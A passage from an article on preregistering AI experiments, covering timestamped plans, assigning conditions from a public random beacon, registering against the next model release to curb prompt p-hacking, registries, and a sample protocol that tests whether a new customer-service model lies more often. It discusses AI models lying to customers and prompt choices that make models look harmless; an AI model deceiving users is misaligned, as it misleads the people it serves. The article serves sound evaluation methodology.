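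This time the other company's Critic caught a larger share of the missed defects, by 18 percentage points (interval 4 to 35). However, 39 of its 66 extra catches came from a single run in which the software rejected two of the rival's replies, one for its format and the other for reaching the new 32,000-token limit. Those failures matter to someone choosing a tool, but they are weak evidence of which model is better at finding defects.

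The repaired software still does not check both companies' replies equally. It can detect a cut-off reply only from the company whose model has a declared length limit. Otterson found no sign that the other company's replies were cut off, but the software would not have detected it if they had been.

### What a preregistration can prove

A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and decision rules. Panossian's is one of the most elaborate in machine learning. It specified the two formats, the statistical test, the validity gates and 27 scientific criteria. Panossian calculated a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and had outside services timestamp it. Anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the published plan is the one that existed in August 2026.

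The software then assigned the formats at random. The US standards agency NIST publishes a new random number every minute, and the plan specified one that would not be published for another two hours. The software hashed that number together with the plan's hash and used the first 16 bits of the result to assign the formats. Panossian could not have known the assignment while writing the plan, or redrawn it afterwards without leaving evidence.

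The plan separated whether the run was valid from whether it supported the hypothesis, and it set the wording for each outcome in advance. If an integrity rule failed, the paper had to name the failure and add, "No confirmatory scientific conclusion is drawn." If the run was valid but missed any criterion, the paper had to state that the hypothesis "was not supported" and list every criterion it missed.

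A strict reading of these rules required the "invalid" sentence for the stage that had harmless timeouts, but Panossian used "not supported". Readers can judge this decision because Panossian published the sealed plan unaltered, including statements that had since become false.

Most studies depart from their plans, so a log of the departures is as useful as the plan. Nikkumbh and colleagues list 14 departures. In one, the team used the outside reader's marks even though they arrived as a pasted list, which the registered rules had said the team would not accept. Otterson's first experiment had 11 amendments, and Otterson reports that only $4.23 of its $11.05 in recorded costs went on runs that counted.

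Different kinds of record give outsiders different amounts of proof.

| Record | What outsiders can verify | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A hash in the team's own log | The plan matches the hash | When the team wrote the plan and the log |
| A public code repository | Roughly when the plan became public, if the host or someone else kept the history | That the team had not already run the experiment |
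| A timestamp from an outside service | The plan existed by that time | That the team had no other plans |
| A public registry | The plan's date, and its existence even if no results ever appear | That nobody had seen the data first |

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, used the weakest of these. Xun recorded hashes of the study's criteria in the study's own audit log, so the dates are only as reliable as the person who kept the log. The hashes were made with MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A dishonest researcher could prepare two such plans and later reveal whichever one suited the results. There is no sign that Xun did so, but a newer hash function and an outside timestamp would have ruled this out with little extra effort.

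Even a perfect timestamp on a plan cannot prove that the plan came before the experiment. Anyone can run a public model in private, find a result and then register a plan to look for it. Panossian concedes that outsiders cannot prove how many times the model provider processed the requests. A team could also register many plans and publish only the one that worked.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

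Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prove that the confirmatory data did not exist when researchers registered their method. The researchers develop the method on current models and register it with a list of eligible model families. They then run the final test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

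The proposal targets p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the answer they want. This is easy to do with language models because small changes to a prompt can change the results. Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two questions with known answers.

| Question for the model | True answer | Counted as a hack | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
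|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of these peer reviews from 2020 did AI write? | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| In what share of these pairs of food diaries did the second day have fewer calories? | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also registered the study itself and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

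The diary results are weaker evidence than they look. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. If all the hacks had been luck, about 69% would have failed on a second attempt with any model, close to the observed 73%. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, the level needed for significance. The peer reviews include a more convincing case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and the next models to give valid answers labelled none.

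The method seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model did. The median wait for the next model is only about 10 days. Using a newer model without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked with at least one combination.

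Safety researchers could use the same method to stop people from choosing prompts that make models look harmless. It suits claims about models in general, such as whether a monitoring technique works. It is less suited to deciding whether one particular model is safe to release, because the next model may actually behave differently.

### Objections to preregistration

Exploratory research can change too quickly for a fixed plan. Nikkumbh and colleagues started coding on 2 November 2026 and were still adding checks on 25 November, many in response to earlier results. Only three of their hypotheses count as confirmatory, and only on two of the three training runs, because they had already seen the third. Requiring a full plan for every idea would have stopped much of this work.

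A team can explore without registering anything, label those results as exploratory, and then register one final test of the finding it wants others to rely on. The registration form can be short. Thomas and colleagues' template for AsPredicted, a free registration site, has eight fields. The final test can also be cheap. Otterson's second experiment, for example, cost about $15.

Thresholds also need checking, because researchers often choose them by convention or guesswork. Panossian required a score of at least 0.15 on a scale from −2 to 2. For one hypothesis, an analysis of the raw responses gave 0.52, while an analysis that replaced the responses with ranks gave 0.07. The plan required both to reach 0.15, so the hypothesis missed that criterion. Panossian noticed only afterwards that the two analyses may not be comparable on the same scale, and the plan does not establish which one measured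 the effect correctly.

The objection is partly right, because moving that threshold could have changed the result on one criterion. The verdict would have been the same, though, since the hypothesis met only 6 of the 27 criteria in each analysis. Fixing a threshold in advance only prevents people from moving it to suit the result. Basing it on the smallest effect of interest makes it less arbitrary, and publishing the estimate with its interval lets readers apply a threshold of their own.

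The most serious objection to registration is that it does not fix a bad test. Otterson notes that publishing the false result "would have violated no procedure", because it came from real runs and confirmed a registered hypothesis. A fixed rule can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Xun tested whether information inside a small model was linked to its behaviour, and one gate required at least 25 of 50 cases to be measurable. Only 11 were. Xun reports that such a link "does not exist", but a shortage of measurable cases is a reason to call the result inconclusive.

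A study needs both registration and instrument checks because they solve different problems. Positive controls and reviews can reveal that a test is broken, while a registered plan makes it harder for researchers to blame a fault only when the result is unwelcome. The plan also preserves the original prediction, so readers can see how much a correction changed the conclusion. Reviewers can help more by criticising the plan before the experiment than the paper after it. In Otterson's study, a reviewer of the draft paper noticed that each condition had started from different tests, and fixing this required the second experiment.

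### Registries and places to publish

The blog post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could then see what others had already tried, and automated researchers could use the negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

The post concludes that the full registry is probably not worth building. A failed attempt is informative only if the people who made it were competent, so someone would have to review the submissions, and good reviewers have better uses for their time. Much safety work is also private. Some results are dangerous to publish, and leaving them out of an otherwise complete registry could point people towards them. The post suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public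 support from well-known researchers.

The concern about competence is weaker if entries must include positive controls and raw counts, because readers can then judge a null result without knowing the team. The concern about dangerous results is harder to answer. A sealed entry could prove when a developer wrote its plan while keeping the contents secret. But outsiders would also need to know how many sealed entries exist, because otherwise the developer could open only the reassuring ones.

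General registries already accept these studies. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes plans public after an embargo. Both practices make it harder to register many plans and reveal only one. Thomas and colleagues also suggest a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models.

Few venues accept a study based on its plan. ESEM, a software engineering conference, had a track for registered reports in 2026. The negative-results track at NeurIPS and the workshops described earlier judge finished papers, so they do not remove the incentive to get an interesting result.

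### A sample protocol

This protocol is for a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a customer-service model lies more often than the current one. The developer would welcome a finding of "no increase", so the gates must be able to block it.

- **Smallest effect of interest:** a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of conversations that contain a lie.
- **Cases:** both versions receive the same 3,000 cases, with 1,000 more in reserve. The comparison uses only cases in which both versions stated the company's policy correctly beforehand.
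- **Blinding:** the versions appear as A and B until the run has passed every gate. Someone outside the team holds the key.
- **Registration:** the team deposits the plan, prompts and code in a public registry before the main run.
- **Restarts:** a restart repeats every case for both versions. The team may restart twice, and every abandoned run counts as aborted.

| Gate, in order | Threshold | Action if it fails |
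|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge can detect lies | A person turns an honest answer into a lie in 200 pilot transcripts from each version. The share that the judge flags must rise by at least 86 points for each. | Do not launch. Try one other judge on new transcripts. If it fails too, the study ends as invalid. |
| 2. The right model received the right prompt | Every logged request has the full prompt and the correct version number. | Stop, repair and restart. |
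| 3. Conversations finish | At least 98% of transcripts are complete for each version. | Stop, repair and restart. |
| 4. The software can read the judge's verdicts | At least 99% are readable for each version. | Repair the parser and reread every stored verdict. If the gate fails again, the study ends as invalid. |
| 5. Someone reads the transcripts | An outside reader finds no serious fault in 50 random transcripts from each version. | Repair the fault for both versions, then rescore or restart. |
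| 6. Enough cases are usable | At least 2,100 | Run the reserve cases on both versions. If there are still too few, the study ends as inconclusive. |

If a run still fails gate 2, 3 or 5 after two restarts, the study also ends as invalid.

The team then calculates a 95% interval for the rise in lying. A judge that passes the first gate should register at least 80% of any real rise, so a 5-point rise would appear as 4 points or more. The team can therefore rule out a 5-point rise only if the whole interval is below 4 points. If both versions lie in 20% of conversations, 2,100 cases give the team about a 90% chance of ruling it out.

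| Ending | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| Invalid run | "The run was invalid because [fault]. We draw no conclusion about lying." |
| Too few usable cases | "We obtained [number] of the 2,100 usable cases we needed. We do not interpret the difference." |
| The interval is above 0 and reaches 4 or more | "The new version lied more often, and the data do not exclude a rise of 5 points or more." |
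| The interval is above 0 and below 4 | "The new version lied more often, but the data exclude a rise of 5 points or more in these conversations." |
| The interval includes 0 and reaches 4 or more | "We detected no rise, but the data do not exclude a rise of 5 points or more." |
| The interval is below 4 and includes 0 or lies below it | "We detected no rise, and the data exclude a rise of 5 points or more in these conversations." |

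The team publishes the estimate and interval for every valid run with enough cases. However the experiment ends, the team also writes, "We launched [number] runs and aborted [number] of them, for these reasons: [reasons]."
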